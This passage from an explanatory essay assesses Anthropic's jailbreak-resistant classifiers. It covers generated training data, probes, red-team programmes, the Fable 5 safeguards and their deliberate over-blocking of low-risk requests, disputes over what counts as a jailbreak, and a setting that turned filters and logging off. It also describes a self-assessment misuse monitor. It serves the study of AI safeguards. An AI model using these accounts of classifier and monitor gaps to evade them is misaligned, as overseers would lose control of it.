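All four systems trained on data from the same kind of rule-based process, so generated data can't explain the differences between them. Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier without special training, by giving their standard input classifier the answers as well as the inputs, and the vulnerability rate halved. The later systems also used newer language models, which may account for some of their gains.

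More generated data might not have achieved the same, since the team trained the probe on about a quarter of its data and found that adding more didn't help. Changing the probe's training loss did help. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also caught more attacks than either caught alone, because the two made different mistakes despite learning from similar data.

The best evidence for the value of the generated data comes from the first paper. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, prompted to act as a filter with only written instructions or 32 examples. The smaller, trained classifiers were more robust. They evidently learned something from the generated examples that they couldn't have learned from a description of the task, and no collection of real attacks as large as the generated training set was available.

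Neither paper tests whether training on real attacks would have worked better. The later classifiers may have been trained on some real attacks anyway. For one evaluation, Cunningham and colleagues chose attacks from people whose conversations had never been used in training, which implies that other people's conversations had.

Researchers would need a control group to measure how much generated data helps a system resist attack. They could randomly assign red-teamers to two systems that differ only in their training data, and give both groups the same questions, time and reward. None of these programmes did this. The questions, prizes and guarded models changed between some of the programmes, and participants may have become more skilled.

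### Wider use in 2026

By June 2026, such classifiers were a standard part of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 describes new ones for cybersecurity, further areas of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of rival AI systems. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company calling them an extension of its earlier classifiers, so they are presumably still trained partly on generated data. After internal and external red-teaming, the company judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

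To launch sooner, Anthropic prioritised catching harmful requests over letting harmless ones through. It divides cybersecurity requests into four written categories, from prohibited to benign, and deliberately blocks many low-risk ones as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It later changed the biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, which makes refusal rates harder to compare with those of the older systems.

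There is also still disagreement about what counts as a break. SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have obtained useful information on sensitive topics from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that measures universality by degree, along with how much an attacker gains and how easy the technique is to find and use. This partly answers Willison's objection.

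Even a good classifier protects only the traffic it is applied to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an internal setting disabled both blocking and logging for those conversations. Attacking the classifier would not have revealed that setting.

Monitoring real use can find problems that invited attackers miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a check in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. Since June, the check had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and had helped the company improve its other classifiers. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure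 agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed.
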